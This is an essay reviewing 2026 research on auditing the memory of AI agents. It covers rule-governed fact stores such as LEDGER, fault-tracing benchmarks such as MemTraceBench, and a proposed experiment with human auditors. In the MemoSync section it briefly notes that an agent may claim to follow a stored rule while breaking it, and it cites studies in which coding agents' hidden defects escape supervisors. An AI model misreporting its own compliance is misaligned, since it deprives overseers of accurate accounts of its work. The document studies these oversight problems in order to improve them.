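A wrong value in memory raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image could answer the question, but by only 10 when another could. So finding a false entry doesn't establish that it caused a particular mistake.

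The study also shows how often a single before-and-after comparison misleads. Across all types of planted error, 267 answers became wrong. Restoring the original fact corrected 209 of them, and 3 stayed wrong. The other 55 were random changes or also occurred with the control, so anyone relying on that comparison would have wrongly blamed the planted error in about one case in five.

The 97% figure applies only to planted wrong values. Jiang and colleagues also examined 467 ordinary failures of a smaller system and could trace 394 of them to a particular stage. Of these, 28% began when the system wrote or updated a record, 34% during retrieval and 38% when the model answered. Faulty stored content therefore explained about 110 of the 467 failures, and an audit of the store alone would not have revealed the cause of the rest.

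In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an error in the memory from that of an error in the conversation. When an assistant makes a false statement, the system may store it, and the user may also accept it and ask a follow-up question that assumes it is true. The researchers created four versions of each dialogue with a simulated user: one with no error, one with the error only in the memory, one with it only in the conversation, and one with it in both.

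They then let the error affect both and tried to repair the damage a few turns later. They measured what remained by asking the model directly about the fact.

| What they restored | Reduction in the error's remaining effect |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 27.5% |
| The memory only | 70.2% |
| Both | 98.3% |

In this case, the stored state explained most of the model's later mistakes, but an auditor examining only the memory would have missed a substantial part of the cause. If the user has already discussed her "Meta expenses" in the July chat, correcting the stored state alone may not redirect the claim.

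The stored error could also outlast its visible effects. With one model, the planted error raised the rate of false statements in ordinary answers by 58 percentage points on the next turn, but by only 4 points twelve turns after the error. The error often remained in the memory or came back when the experimenters asked about it directly, especially with a memory that kept each exchange as a separate entry, because nothing removed the false one. Xiao and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters and conversations of 15 turns, and they tested the repairs on only one model, so the percentages are a weak guide to current agents.

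### Auditing each item after an answer

Running an agent 40 times for every answer would be far too expensive for routine use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, describe a cheaper check for coding agents. Before each task, the developer sees which memory items the system proposes to put in the context and can add or remove some. Afterwards, an audit gives each item one of four verdicts:

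- Violated: the agent did not follow the item.
- Shaped: the item changed what the agent did.
- Not applicable: nothing in the task called for it.
- No visible effect.

The system marks a verdict "self-reported" if it relies on the agent's own citations, and "audit-found" if it comes from a separate model call that compares the whole exchange with the items in the context. In the paper's example, a developer has a rule that prices must be whole numbers of cents. The agent charges a test order of $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250, and the audit finds the violation even if the agent never cited the rule.

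The separation is valuable because an agent may claim to follow a rule while breaking it. But an audit-found verdict is still a model's reading of a transcript. It can be strong evidence of a violation, since anyone can compare 12.5 with 1250. A verdict of "shaped" is harder to establish, because a competent coding agent might have used whole cents without the rule, and the audit doesn't remove the item and run the task again to check.

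Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people who had used AI coding assistants. Each participant worked on two web applications over four sessions, using MemoSync, an automatic memory or a shared text file. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far each memory item had been applied in the code, and a separate model rated the same items from the finished code. The average difference between the two ratings was 0.19 with MemoSync, 0.42 with the automatic memory and 0.38 with the text file.

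People using MemoSync judged more accurately whether the code matched their stored instructions. They also scored 59.8% of the maximum on the programming tasks, compared with 47.7% for people using automatic memory and 51.1% for people using the text file. The study compared whole systems, so it can't show how much the audit contributed. It measured agreement between the code and the instructions, which doesn't show that the memory caused the agent to write that code.

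Nine other developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One wrote a paper while the agent worked, and returned to find that the audit had flagged an instruction the agent hadn't followed. The developer said the mistake would previously have gone unnoticed. This is only one person's account, but it describes the kind of routine error that a lightweight audit can catch.

*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) applies a similar approach to agents in general. For each item that enters the context, a model judges its quality, whether the agent used it and what effects followed. Fixed rules combine these judgements into a verdict and link it to the item's history. An auditor could then see, for example, that an entry came from a March message, reached the prompt in July and probably influenced the answer. The same judgements always produce the same verdict, but the judgement about influence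 still comes from a model.

### What rules can settle

Fixed rules can determine which memories are eligible to enter the context. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a model labels each memory with attributes such as whom it concerns and how certain it is. A fixed policy then admits or excludes the memory for the current question based on those labels, and excluded memories do not appear in the prompt at all.

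This can let an auditor rule out a stored entry as a direct influence on the model. If the policy excluded the Meta entry in July, the model didn't draw on it directly, so she can turn to the chat, the attached files and the tool results. She should also check for related items, such as a stored fact about Meta's health plan. If the policy wrongly admitted the entry, she can see which of the model's labels led to that decision.

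NeuSymMS could already provide much of this, because it uses fixed rules to choose the facts for its prompt. Like a log-based memory, it would have to save a list of what went into each prompt, but an auditor could use the rules to see why a fact was or wasn't included.

Lifecycle rules can't show what the model did with the list. They run before the model call, and 30 accurate facts in a prompt are compatible with many different answers. An auditor who needs to know which fact affected the answer still has to run the repeated tests.

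For some actions, designers can avoid the problem by using ordinary code instead of the model to make the choice. The code could copy the active employer from the store into the address field of the expense claim, and the model would write only the description. The stored state would then fully explain where the claim went. This works for forms and database updates, but not for free-text advice, such as the agent's answer when the user asks whether she should leave Google.

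## What the comparative tests measured

Two 2026 studies come closest to testing the claim about rules directly. One compares a rule-governed fact store with logs and with Mem0, but it measures what the agent received and answered, not how well anyone could audit the memory. The other scores attempts to find the step that caused a wrong answer, which is much closer to an auditor's job, but it doesn't include a rule-governed store.

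### How LEDGER changes a fact

*LEDGER: Auditable Agent Memory Under Change* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule-governed store. (A different paper, by Kim, Miao and Liu, is also called LEDGER.) A language model extracts candidate facts from each session. Fixed rules then determine which value counts as current, how far to trust each source and what to remove.

Each fact fills a slot, such as the database that a service uses. It also has a source and a validity interval, the period in which the memory treats it as true. The rules must handle five kinds of change, which the table illustrates with an invented billing service.

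| Event | Kind of change | What the memory should hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March: the user says that billing runs on PostgreSQL 14 | Introduce | PostgreSQL 14, from 3 March |
| 10 April: the output of a test mentions PostgreSQL 14 | Restate | The same value |
| 2 June: the user says that billing has moved to PostgreSQL 16 | Update | PostgreSQL 14 until 2 June, and PostgreSQL 16 from then on |
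| 5 July: an old document gives the database as MySQL | Contradict | PostgreSQL 16 as the current value, with MySQL kept out of the agent's context |
| 1 August: the user asks the agent to forget which database billing uses | Delete | No database for billing |

An update adds an end date to the old value instead of overwriting it, so the store can still show what billing ran on in April. The published NeuSymMS table has no such end date.

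The July row depends on how much each source is trusted. Documents and the assistant's own statements rank below the user, so neither can replace what she said. A document may fill an empty slot, but an assistant's guess may not. NeuSymMS's latest-value rule does not take the speaker into account, so an assistant's wrong guess could replace the user's statement if the extractor picked up the guess.

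LEDGER's intervals start when someone states a value, not when it became true. If the user mentions on 2 June that the upgrade from PostgreSQL 14 happened in April, the store will still give version 14 for 1 May. An auditor can use the intervals to check what the agent had been told by a certain date, but they are a less reliable guide to what was true.

A second version, LEDGER+EP, also keeps the raw conversation turns and searches them by keyword. In "fallback" mode, it adds raw turns only when the ledger has no answer to a question. In "augment" mode, it adds them to every question, after the ledger's fact.

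### A workload with two scores

Islam and colleagues tested these systems on simulated histories of coding agents. A program generates users who own several services and gives each service three to five facts, drawn from nine kinds, such as its test command, cloud region or message queue. It then changes the facts over many sessions, which also contain small talk and tool calls. At intervals, the systems must answer questions about current values, past values, deleted values and things nobody mentioned.

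All the memories passed their evidence, meaning the text they had selected, to the same model (gpt-4.1-mini). The program scored both the evidence and the model's answer by looking for the right value and for four kinds of wrong one:

- stale values, which a later update had replaced
- future values, which came after the date in the question
- contaminated values, which came from a less trusted source that contradicted the user
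- deleted values

The table gives the main results. The evidence and deletion columns count questions out of 512 on the five sets of histories that the researchers used during development. The third column leaves out deleted values, which have their own column. The last column comes from five further sets, which the researchers ran once at the end.

| Memory | Correct answers | Wrong value in the evidence | Deleted value in the evidence / in the answer | Correct answers on held-out histories |
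|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay of the history | 82.1% | 249 | 46 / 4 | 83.3% |
| Transcript retrieval (five best matches) | 74.8% | 195 | 39 / 0 | 78.5% |
| Mem0 | 66.8% | 107 | 18 / 17 | 66.2% |
| LEDGER | 90.9% | 4 | 0 / 0 | 88.2% |
| LEDGER+EP, fallback | 94.3% | 16 | 0 / 0 | 91.1% |
| LEDGER+EP, augment | 94.4% | 193 | 0 / 0 | 91.8% |

LEDGER+EP in fallback mode beat full replay by 12.2 percentage points on the development histories and by 7.8 on the held-out ones. The systems ranked in the same order on both sets, but the development results somewhat overstate LEDGER+EP's advantage.

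Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the same people wrote LEDGER, the workload and the function that decides which answers are correct. The workload also builds in LEDGER's trust policy, because contradictions come only from documents and the assistant, and they are always wrong. The test therefore shows that LEDGER follows its policy well, but not whether the policy is good. In 45 of the 65 answers in which full replay gave a wrong value, the model had used a document or the assistant's guess over the user's own statement. With real users, that would sometimes be the right choice, for example when a developer misremembers which version of PostgreSQL a service runs and the documentation is correct.

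### What clean evidence is worth

The gap between 16 and 249 is the strongest result in the paper, and it supports the idea that rules can keep superseded facts away from an agent. It is much less relevant to auditing, because the score counts an old value in a dated log as an error, while an auditor would expect to find that value in the history.

Islam and colleagues report that the evidence was fully correct for 91.7% of questions with LEDGER and 21.9% with full replay. This comparison needs care because, when a memory doesn't hold the answer to a question, it can pass only by signalling that it has no answer, which full replay cannot do. With no memory at all, the answering model got 29.5% of the questions right, presumably those where the correct response was to decline. Full replay automatically fails all of those at the evidence stage, so it could not have scored much above 70%.

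The augment results also show that the model can answer correctly even when its context includes a wrong value. Augment mode supplied a wrong value almost as often as transcript retrieval did (193 questions against 195), yet its answers were as good as those of fallback mode. The model seems to have relied on the ledger's fact, which came first in the context.

*StaleBench*, which has no connection with LEDGER, tests how much old values matter. In one comparison, for each of 468 questions, two memories put the same statement first, and that statement gave the current value 98.9% of the time. But one memory also left superseded versions below it.

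| Answering model | Old versions removed | Old versions left in | Old versions left in, with years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5:14b | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| glm-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

Old values made the model's answers much worse when it couldn't see which value was newer. Adding the year to each statement prevented nearly all of this, without any rule to retire old values. This favours a log with dated entries, if the dates are right.

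A model can also keep a store largely free of outdated values without lifecycle rules. *StaleBench* includes a reimplementation of ERASE, in which a model rereads the five stored facts closest to each new statement and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. With glm-4.6 as the model, only 6% of the 150 test questions retrieved both a current and an outdated value. With the smaller model, ERASE sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement had not mentioned, and searches afterwards returned no version of 13.3% of the test facts. LEDGER's advantage over Mem0 therefore can't be attributed to rules alone, and Islam and colleagues note that the two systems also differ in extraction, retrieval and how they match questions to facts.

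Marking a fact as outdated helps only if retrieval uses the mark. In the *StaleBench* test, Graphiti, a memory that stores facts as a graph, correctly invalidated 157 of 179 superseded facts, but its default search did not use these marks. The default search ranked the current value first for 34.7% of questions, compared with 83.3% once the search used the marks. An auditor who inspected that store would find a person's old employer correctly marked as invalid, and would have no reason to suspect that the agent was still receiving it.

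### The questions LEDGER got wrong

Without the raw turns, LEDGER failed 47 of the 512 questions. Islam and colleagues traced each failure to its cause.

| Failures | What went wrong | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The system found no slot that matched the question | Matching questions to slots |
| 16 | The question concerned a date before the first value that the extractor had caught | Extraction |
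| 4 | The extractor missed an update, so the old value stayed current | Extraction |
| 2 | The rules held back an assistant's guess, which left no answer | Trust policy |
| 5 | The evidence was right, but the model declined to answer | Answering |

The system did not misapply a rule in any of these cases. This is useful for anyone who wants predictable updates, but it also means that a trace of the rules would have looked correct in all 47. In one of the four stale cases, a message mentioned a new build system only indirectly ("build #812 reported by Jenkins"). The extractor proposed nothing, so no rule fired. An auditor who opened the store would see the old build system with a genuine source and an open interval, and would have to read the log to discover the mistake.

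The trace can still help her rule out a fault in how the rules ran. If she reruns the rules on the saved candidates and gets the stored value, the fault must lie in what the rules received or in what happened after they ran. She couldn't separate these causes as cleanly in a memory that lets a model choose each update.

The 20 matching failures differ because the fact may be in the store under another name. A typical question was where a service "publishes its events", when the slot was labelled as its message queue. Some slots also used a shortened form of the service's name. Inspecting the store would reveal the right value, but explaining the agent's failure would require a record of how the system interpreted the question.

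Matching would probably be harder in real conversations, where wording varies, because the workload uses fixed sentence templates. In *StaleBench*, a simple method that matched facts by the full name of the person or organisation ranked the current value first for 97.2% of questions when every statement repeated that name. This fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. LEDGER uses a language model for matching and should do much better, but the workload provides little evidence of how much better.

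In another comparison, four handwritten text patterns replaced the language model that extracts facts for LEDGER, and correct answers fell from 90.9% to 39.5%. LEDGER depends heavily on this extraction step because its rules only decide what to do with extracted facts and can't recover any that were missed.

Islam and colleagues also changed two rules while replaying every extraction from a saved copy, so that nothing else could vary. Holding back values that only the assistant had stated turned two of six wrong answers into refusals and changed nothing else. Holding back values that first came from documents lost nine correct answers and fixed none, so the final system lets documents introduce a value. This is the study's clearest evidence for the claim about auditing, because it showed exactly how a different policy would have handled the same history. However, the researchers didn't test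 the trust ranking as a whole or reduce the system to its simplest rules as Mullick and Tüzün did with Fortunate Recall.

### Questions about the past

Auditors often ask about the past, and full replay of the history did slightly better than LEDGER on such questions. Full replay answered 74 of 93 historical questions correctly, compared with 69 for LEDGER and 27 for Mem0. Mem0's updates overwrite the old text, and in 27 cases it gave a later value for an earlier date. LEDGER mostly failed because it had missed the first mention of a fact. Adding the raw turns fixed many of these failures, and the number of questions the whole system got wrong fell from 47 to 29.

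In a longer simulation of 540 days, full replay of the log fell from 89.4% correct at the first checkpoint to 70.5% at the last, while LEDGER+EP in fallback mode stayed between 89.7% and 96.2%. But the history had grown to only about 4,400 tokens per question, or roughly 3,300 words, which a person could read in a quarter of an hour. The model's decline is therefore weak evidence of whether a human auditor would have had trouble with the same log.

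### What happened to deleted facts

The deletion results are impressive within their limits. The user described the fact she wanted removed without repeating its value. Neither LEDGER nor LEDGER+EP ever sent a deleted value to the model. LEDGER+EP also removes matching raw turns and prevents their source events from being written again.

The other memories show why an audit of deletion has to check the evidence sent to the model. Full replay sent deleted values on 46 questions, but the model repeated them in only 4 answers, because its input also included the request to forget. Transcript retrieval sent deleted values on 39 questions and the model never repeated one, so a test that only asked the agent questions would have found no failures.

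The workload makes deletion easier than it would be in practice, because each of a user's facts has a different value. In a real log, two services may both run on PostgreSQL 14. If the user asks to delete that fact for one service and the system removes turns by searching for that text, it could also erase the evidence for the other service.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of six memory systems, and of a model that saw the whole conversation, on 135 requests to forget information. Each request covered a single fact, a category such as all medical information, a period of time, or a conclusion that the user never stated but that followed from other facts. To pass, a system had to forget the target, resist five kinds of attempt to extract it, keep unrelated facts and still be able to learn facts similar to the target. The test also ran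 a parallel conversation without the request to check that the system had stored the target in the first place.

No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most systems passed none. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 correctly answered 89.7% of questions about the target facts without a request to forget them, but after a request it successfully forgot on only 8.5% of questions. LangMem forgot more often (37.9%) but kept only 20.0% of the unrelated facts. Xie and colleagues did not test LEDGER, but their results make its clean record on single facts look more valuable. The results also show that LEDGER's own workload leaves out many kinds of request.

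### LEDGER on someone else's questions

Islam and colleagues also ran the systems on 210 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark they did not help design. The ledger alone answered 41.0% correctly. LEDGER+EP in augment mode and full replay both reached 74.8%, although LEDGER+EP used about 1% as much text. The uncertainty interval for the difference is ±6.2 points, so the equal scores don't show that the systems are equally good.

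Plain keyword search of the transcript scored 71.4%, so LEDGER+EP in augment mode gained only 3.3 points over it (calculated before rounding). The benchmark mostly asks for single details mentioned in chats about other topics. LEDGER never answers from information that only the assistant stated, and the ledger alone scored 3% on questions about the assistant's own statements.

Many of the correct answers in augment mode therefore depended on raw turns, and an auditor would need both the log and the ledger to explain one. Outside the workload built for it, LEDGER's results support adding rules to a log more strongly than replacing the log with rules.

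### Tracing a wrong answer to one operation

MemTraceBench tests whether an investigator can locate a fault, which LEDGER's evaluation does not test. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *MemTrace: Tracing and Attributing Errors in Large Language Model Memory Systems*. (The *MemTrace* by Long, Chen and colleagues, with its 13 memory configurations, is a different paper.) The investigator is an AI agent, but an engineer would recognise the task.

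The researchers added tracing statements to the code of four memory systems to record each run as a graph. Some nodes are operations, such as extracting facts, updating an entry or searching the store. Others are the data that operations read and write, such as a message, a memory entry or an answer. When an operation changes an entry, the graph adds the new version and keeps the old one. In the change-of-employer example, an investigator could trace the June message through the extractor to a stored entry about Google, then through the search to the July answer.

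The graphs are large, with an average of about 2,260 nodes and 3,610 connections. Given a wrong answer, the correct one and the record of the run, the agent has to name the earliest decisive fault. An operation *o* in a graph *G* qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The output of *o* is wrong.
2. Every operation upstream of *o* worked correctly.
3. *Z*(*G*^(*o*,\*)) = 0, where *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and *G*^(*o*,\*) is the same run with the output of *o* corrected and everything downstream done perfectly.

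Extraction is the decisive fault if the extractor saved nothing from the June message, the search returned only the Meta entry, and the model answered "Meta". The search and the answer were reasonable given what the store held. If the store contained the Google entry but the search did not return it, the search is the decisive fault.

The four systems were plain retrieval, Mem0, EverMemOS (which extracts memories and can rewrite a query if its first search finds too little) and a "long-context" memory that keeps a running history within 32,000 tokens. Human annotators labelled failures until they had 40 from each system, or 160 in all.

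Finding the fault was hard even for these annotators. They came from the research team, knew the systems well and had more than ten pages of guidelines. Three of them labelled each case independently, and pairs disagreed on 3% to 46% of the cases they shared. Their interface could also show an automatic diagnosis before they decided, which may have biased some labels towards it.

The memory system was not to blame for 70 of the 230 apparent failures that were labelled, or about 30%. In 67 of these, the benchmark's own question or answer was at fault, and in the other 3 the automatic judge had wrongly marked down a good answer. That left 160 failures. An auditor should probably check that an answer was wrong before looking for the reason.

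### Following the graph or searching the log

Deng and colleagues compared two ways of finding a faulty operation. The graph method starts from messages that seem relevant and follows the connections forward, one operation at a time. The search method discards the connections, sorts the operations by time into a log and lets the agent search it for any text pattern. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 identified the exact faulty operation using each method.

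| Memory system | Graph method | Search method |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 65.8% | 87.5% |
| Mem0 | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| EverMemOS | 7.5% | 35.0% |
| Long-context memory | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| All four | 38.1% | 46.3% |

The searchable log did better overall and used about 299,000 tokens and 48 seconds per failure, compared with 1.9 million tokens and four minutes for the graph. The difference for Mem0 is too small to be meaningful, since four percentage points is fewer than two failures out of 40.

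The order reversed with GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker investigator, which named the right operation in 14.2% of cases with the graph and 9.4% with the search. When it could search freely, it tended to look for words from the correct answer, fail to find them among the stored memories and attribute the error to the extractor. The graph forced it to follow events in order. Explicit structure therefore seems to help models that search poorly and hinder those that already search well.

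A third approach is to give the model the whole flattened log and ask for a verdict, but the logs were too long for this. Every system's logs exceeded a million tokens, and those of the more advanced systems approached ten million. For this baseline, Deng and colleagues kept only the last 600,000 tokens, which cut at least 40% of a typical log and as much as 94% of the largest. The cut removed the oldest entries, where an extractor's early mistakes would be. They also tried having a model read the log in pieces while keeping notes, but it was so slow and inaccurate that they left it out of the comparison. A poor result from reading a log in one go is therefore not evidence against logs that an auditor can search.

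*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) found something similar for agent faults in general. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the type of fault on its first guess in 24.8% of 250 cases when it read structured traces and 21.6% when it read raw ones. The main benefit of structure in that test was lower cost, since the raw traces cost 8.6 times as much to process.

### Why the four systems scored so differently

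The MemTraceBench scores depend partly on how many places a fault could occur, so they don't rank the memories by how auditable they are. Plain retrieval has no extractor and never rewrites its entries, so a failure must come from either the search or the answer, and a random guess between the two would be right about half the time. This gave the investigator an easier task than it had with Mem0. Its 87.5% is still a good result, and it counts in favour of log retrieval as a memory with few places where a fault can occur.

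The results for the long-context memory are harder to reconcile with the claim about rules. A fixed procedure updates this memory without a model, yet even the better method found only 20% of its faults. Much of the difficulty came from needed information that had been lost in an earlier update. The investigator repeatedly checked whether the memory still contained the information, then lost track and blamed retrieval, although this memory has no retrieval step and gives the model everything it still holds. A person who understood the design would not make that mistake, but the result shows that deterministic updates alone do not make faults easy to find.

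The graph method improved more when given the relevant source messages than when given a short description of the system's stages. With GPT-5.4, on the three systems other than long-context memory, it found 44.2% of faults with neither, 45.8% with the description, 54.2% with the messages, and 58.3% with both. This supports keeping good provenance links in any kind of memory.

Those links also have to be correct. *StaleBench* found that in one release of Mem0, 62% of memories had an identifier that pointed to a statement about a different person or organisation from the one in the memory. An auditor who followed such a link would reach a real message unrelated to the memory. The cause is unknown, and in a small separate test the same release attached the identifiers correctly.

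MemTraceBench used the correct answer to guide its search for relevant messages, but an auditor may not have that answer. The initial search found 70.3% of the source messages with the correct answer, 59.5% with only the user's question, and 62.2% with the question and the system's wrong answer.

Even imperfect diagnoses were useful for repairs. Deng and colleagues used the graph method to find faults in Mem0 on three long conversations, then had a model rewrite only the prompts involved in each faulty operation. Mem0's accuracy rose by 7.62 percentage points on seven other conversations. But an investigator who has to say why one particular expense claim went to Meta needs more than a diagnosis that is right most of the time.

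### Where a rule-governed store would fit

MemTraceBench weakens the claim that an auditor needs lifecycle rules to trace changes. In Mem0, a model decides how to update the memory, yet the researchers could record every version of an entry by adding statements to Mem0's code. They needed two statements to record deletions. The resulting trace shows what changed and what information the model was given, but not why the model made its choice.

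A rule-governed store might still make the task easier by ruling out one possible cause of error. Some of Mem0's faults occurred when the model updated an entry. According to an automatically generated report on these failures, one entry recorded that a user had a new tennis racket from a sports shop downtown. The model replaced this with a remark about improving her game with a new racket, which omitted the shop. In another case, it overwrote the record of a man's visit to one car show with his visit to a later one.

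LEDGER would have kept the earlier wording of the racket entry, because it closes old facts instead of rewriting them. Mem0's add-only version would have kept it too. But fixed rules would also have replaced the first car show with the second if a designer had given "last car show attended" a single slot. The auditor could then have explained the replacement exactly, and she could have recovered the earlier visit if the system kept closed intervals, but the agent would still have had only one car show in its current memory.

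## An experiment that would test the claim

Nobody has yet measured how well people can audit a rule-governed memory. To support the claim, someone has to give auditors the same incidents with different kinds of memory and count how often they explain the incidents correctly.

### What to score

Suppose a user works at Meta and writes on 3 June that her sister is starting at Google. The extractor mistakenly records Google as the user's employer, and a rule retires the Meta entry. On 14 July, the agent sends the user's expense claim to Google.

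| Measure | A full answer in this incident |
|---|---|
| Finding the faulty step | The extractor misread the message about the sister |
| Dating it | 3 June |
| Naming the affected facts | The false Google entry and the wrongly retired Meta entry, and no others |
| Correcting it | A repair after which a rerun sends the claim to Meta and unrelated facts stay as they were |
| Not accusing a sound step | A verdict of "no fault" in a similar case where the user really had changed jobs |
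| Time taken | Minutes to the final answer |
| Confidence when wrong | A rating from 1 to 7, averaged over wrong answers |

The experimenters should name finding the faulty step as the main outcome before they collect any data. They can borrow MemTraceBench's definition of the earliest decisive fault, but Deng and colleagues limited it mainly to failures with one decisive fault, so the graders need a rule for incidents with two.

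An auditor who answers "14 July" has given the date when the error became recognisable, which can be months after it began. The memory experiment should therefore record the two times separately, as *When to Intervene* (2026) does in its study of 1,403 errors by agents that browse the web and edit documents.

The experiment needs sound cases because an auditor can find more faults simply by flagging more steps. Signal detection theory uses two rates to separate her ability to detect faults from her tendency to report them. *H* is the share of faulty cases in which she reports a fault, and *F* is the share of sound cases in which she does.

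*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher *d*′ means the auditor distinguishes faulty cases from sound ones better, and a lower *c* means she calls cases faulty more readily. An auditor with *H* = 80% and *F* = 20% has a *d*′ of 1.68 and a *c* of 0. Another with *H* = 95% and *F* = 48% has a *d*′ of 1.70 and a *c* of −0.80. The second auditor catches more faults almost entirely because she calls more cases faulty, since the two distinguish faulty cases from sound ones about equally well.

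*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in model auditors. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's conditions. The evidence stayed the same, but the recommending assistant's account of its own checks ranged from nothing to a detailed walkthrough. The auditors caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but they rejected 39% of the sound recommendations when there was no account and 60% when the account was detailed. The detailed account would be worth having only if a missed error were at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

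The effect came mainly from three of the models, and results for two Claude Opus models barely changed. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. A rule trace is also a detailed account of checks, so it could make some auditors suspicious of sound updates.

### What people do with rules and traces

The time people need to apply a set of rules depends on more than the number of rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and analysed data from the 367 who met their criteria, which included passing practice questions. Participants used short sets of rules to work out which meals or medicines would suit imaginary aliens. Each extra line added about one second to the time taken to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about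 six. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The rule sets were also short, with at most ten lines besides the definitions.

Lifecycle rules rely on defined concepts such as "short-term", "personal" and "single-valued", so even a small set of rules may be slow to use. People were least accurate on counterfactual questions about whether a verdict would change if one input did. The auditors in the experiment should therefore have a tool that reruns the rules on changed inputs. Otherwise, the experiment won't measure one of the main advantages of fixed rules.

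The format of the rules also matters. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, found that people were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules. Displaying the rules in a hard-to-read format could therefore make them seem less auditable than they are.

Understanding a mechanism doesn't necessarily help people notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. People who saw a formula with two inputs were best at predicting what the model would say. But when the model badly overpriced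 an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

This is the most worrying result for the claim about rules, because the Mountain View mistake also came from applying clear rules to a bad input. The later experiments suggest two remedies. People who saw the formula corrected the model better when they had made their own estimates first, and the gap nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments. The memory experiment could ask half the auditors to write down what is in the source messages before they open the rule trace.

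Studies of people checking AI agents give mixed results, but in one of them a visual display made people faster and more accurate. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people multiple-choice questions about ten runs of a coding agent. Each person saw five runs in the agent's ordinary log display and five in a visual trace. They answered 76% correctly in an average of 99.7 seconds with the log, and 95% in 44.0 seconds with the visual trace. Both displays used the same runs, so the gain came from presentation. If the memory experiment gave the rule-governed store a polished display and the log a plain terminal, the display could produce a similar gain that would be wrongly attributed to the rules.

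Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave twelve people the harder task of deciding whether a web-browsing agent's answers were right. A new display listed the agent's task requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
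| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors faster with the display, but they were hardly more accurate and were more confident when they were wrong. With only 48 verdicts per display, the accuracy result is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a gain of about 20 percentage points. The rise in confidence is also based on few answers, but it is a good reason to measure confidence separately, because an auditor who is certain of a wrong verdict will probably close the case, when doubt might have led them to ask a colleague.

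People can be overconfident even without any special display. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. The participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### The histories and their faults

All the memories should process the same histories, each covering several months of messages and tool results. People who did not design any of the memories should write the histories or collect them from users who consent. LEDGER's longest histories were short enough to read in 15 minutes. A history of 100,000 words would take nearly seven hours to read, so an auditor with 20 minutes would have to rely on the memory's records and search tools.

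| Planted fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Bad extraction | The extractor records the sister's new job as the user's |
| Wrong supersession | The user starts consulting for Google while staying at Meta, and the memory retires Meta |
| Wrongful expiry | The user mentions a November flight in June, and the memory drops it a day later |
| Retrieval miss | The memory holds the new employer, but the read path leaves it out of the prompt |
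| Unused evidence | The prompt contains the new employer, but the agent copies the old one from a form |

About half the cases should contain no memory fault, and some of these should look suspicious. For example, the user might return to Meta after two months at Google. The auditors should learn how each memory works, but not whether a case contains a fault. Graders should not know which memory the auditors used.

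Planting faults is the only practical way to get enough of some types. Deng and colleagues found no deletion errors among the failures they examined, and deletions made up only 1.02% of Mem0's changes. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find the decisive step in failed agent runs. It identified the exact step in 90.86% of runs with injected faults and 27.06% of runs with natural failures. Part of the gap probably comes from length, since the injected runs had about six candidate steps each and the natural ones about 27. The memory experiment should still include some natural faults and report them separately.

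A plain log can't have the first three faults in the table, because it doesn't extract, replace or expire anything. Comparisons with the log should therefore use only the last two faults and the sound cases. The experimenters should also report how often each memory goes wrong when no fault has been deliberately introduced. Otherwise the results won't show the advantage of a design that avoids a fault altogether.

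The comparison between rules and a model that chooses updates can be tighter, because both can start from the same saved candidate facts. The experimenters can also select histories in which both made the same wrong change on their own, so nobody has to plant an error and invent a reason for it. One group of auditors would investigate the error using the rule trace, and the other would use the model's prompt, output and stated reason.

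The order of the cases also matters. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. They also improved from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their first results. The memory experiment should randomise the order of the cases and withhold participants' results until the end.

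### Three ingredients in eight combinations

A rule-governed store usually combines structured records, deterministic rules and a retained event log, so comparing it with a summary alone can't show which of the three helped. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a comparison with this limitation. Its baseline was the same spreadsheet agent without any of the new features. The baseline agent made its changes and then summarised them.

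A factorial design tests every combination. The last column gives the percentage of faults that auditors locate correctly. These scores are invented to show how to read the table.

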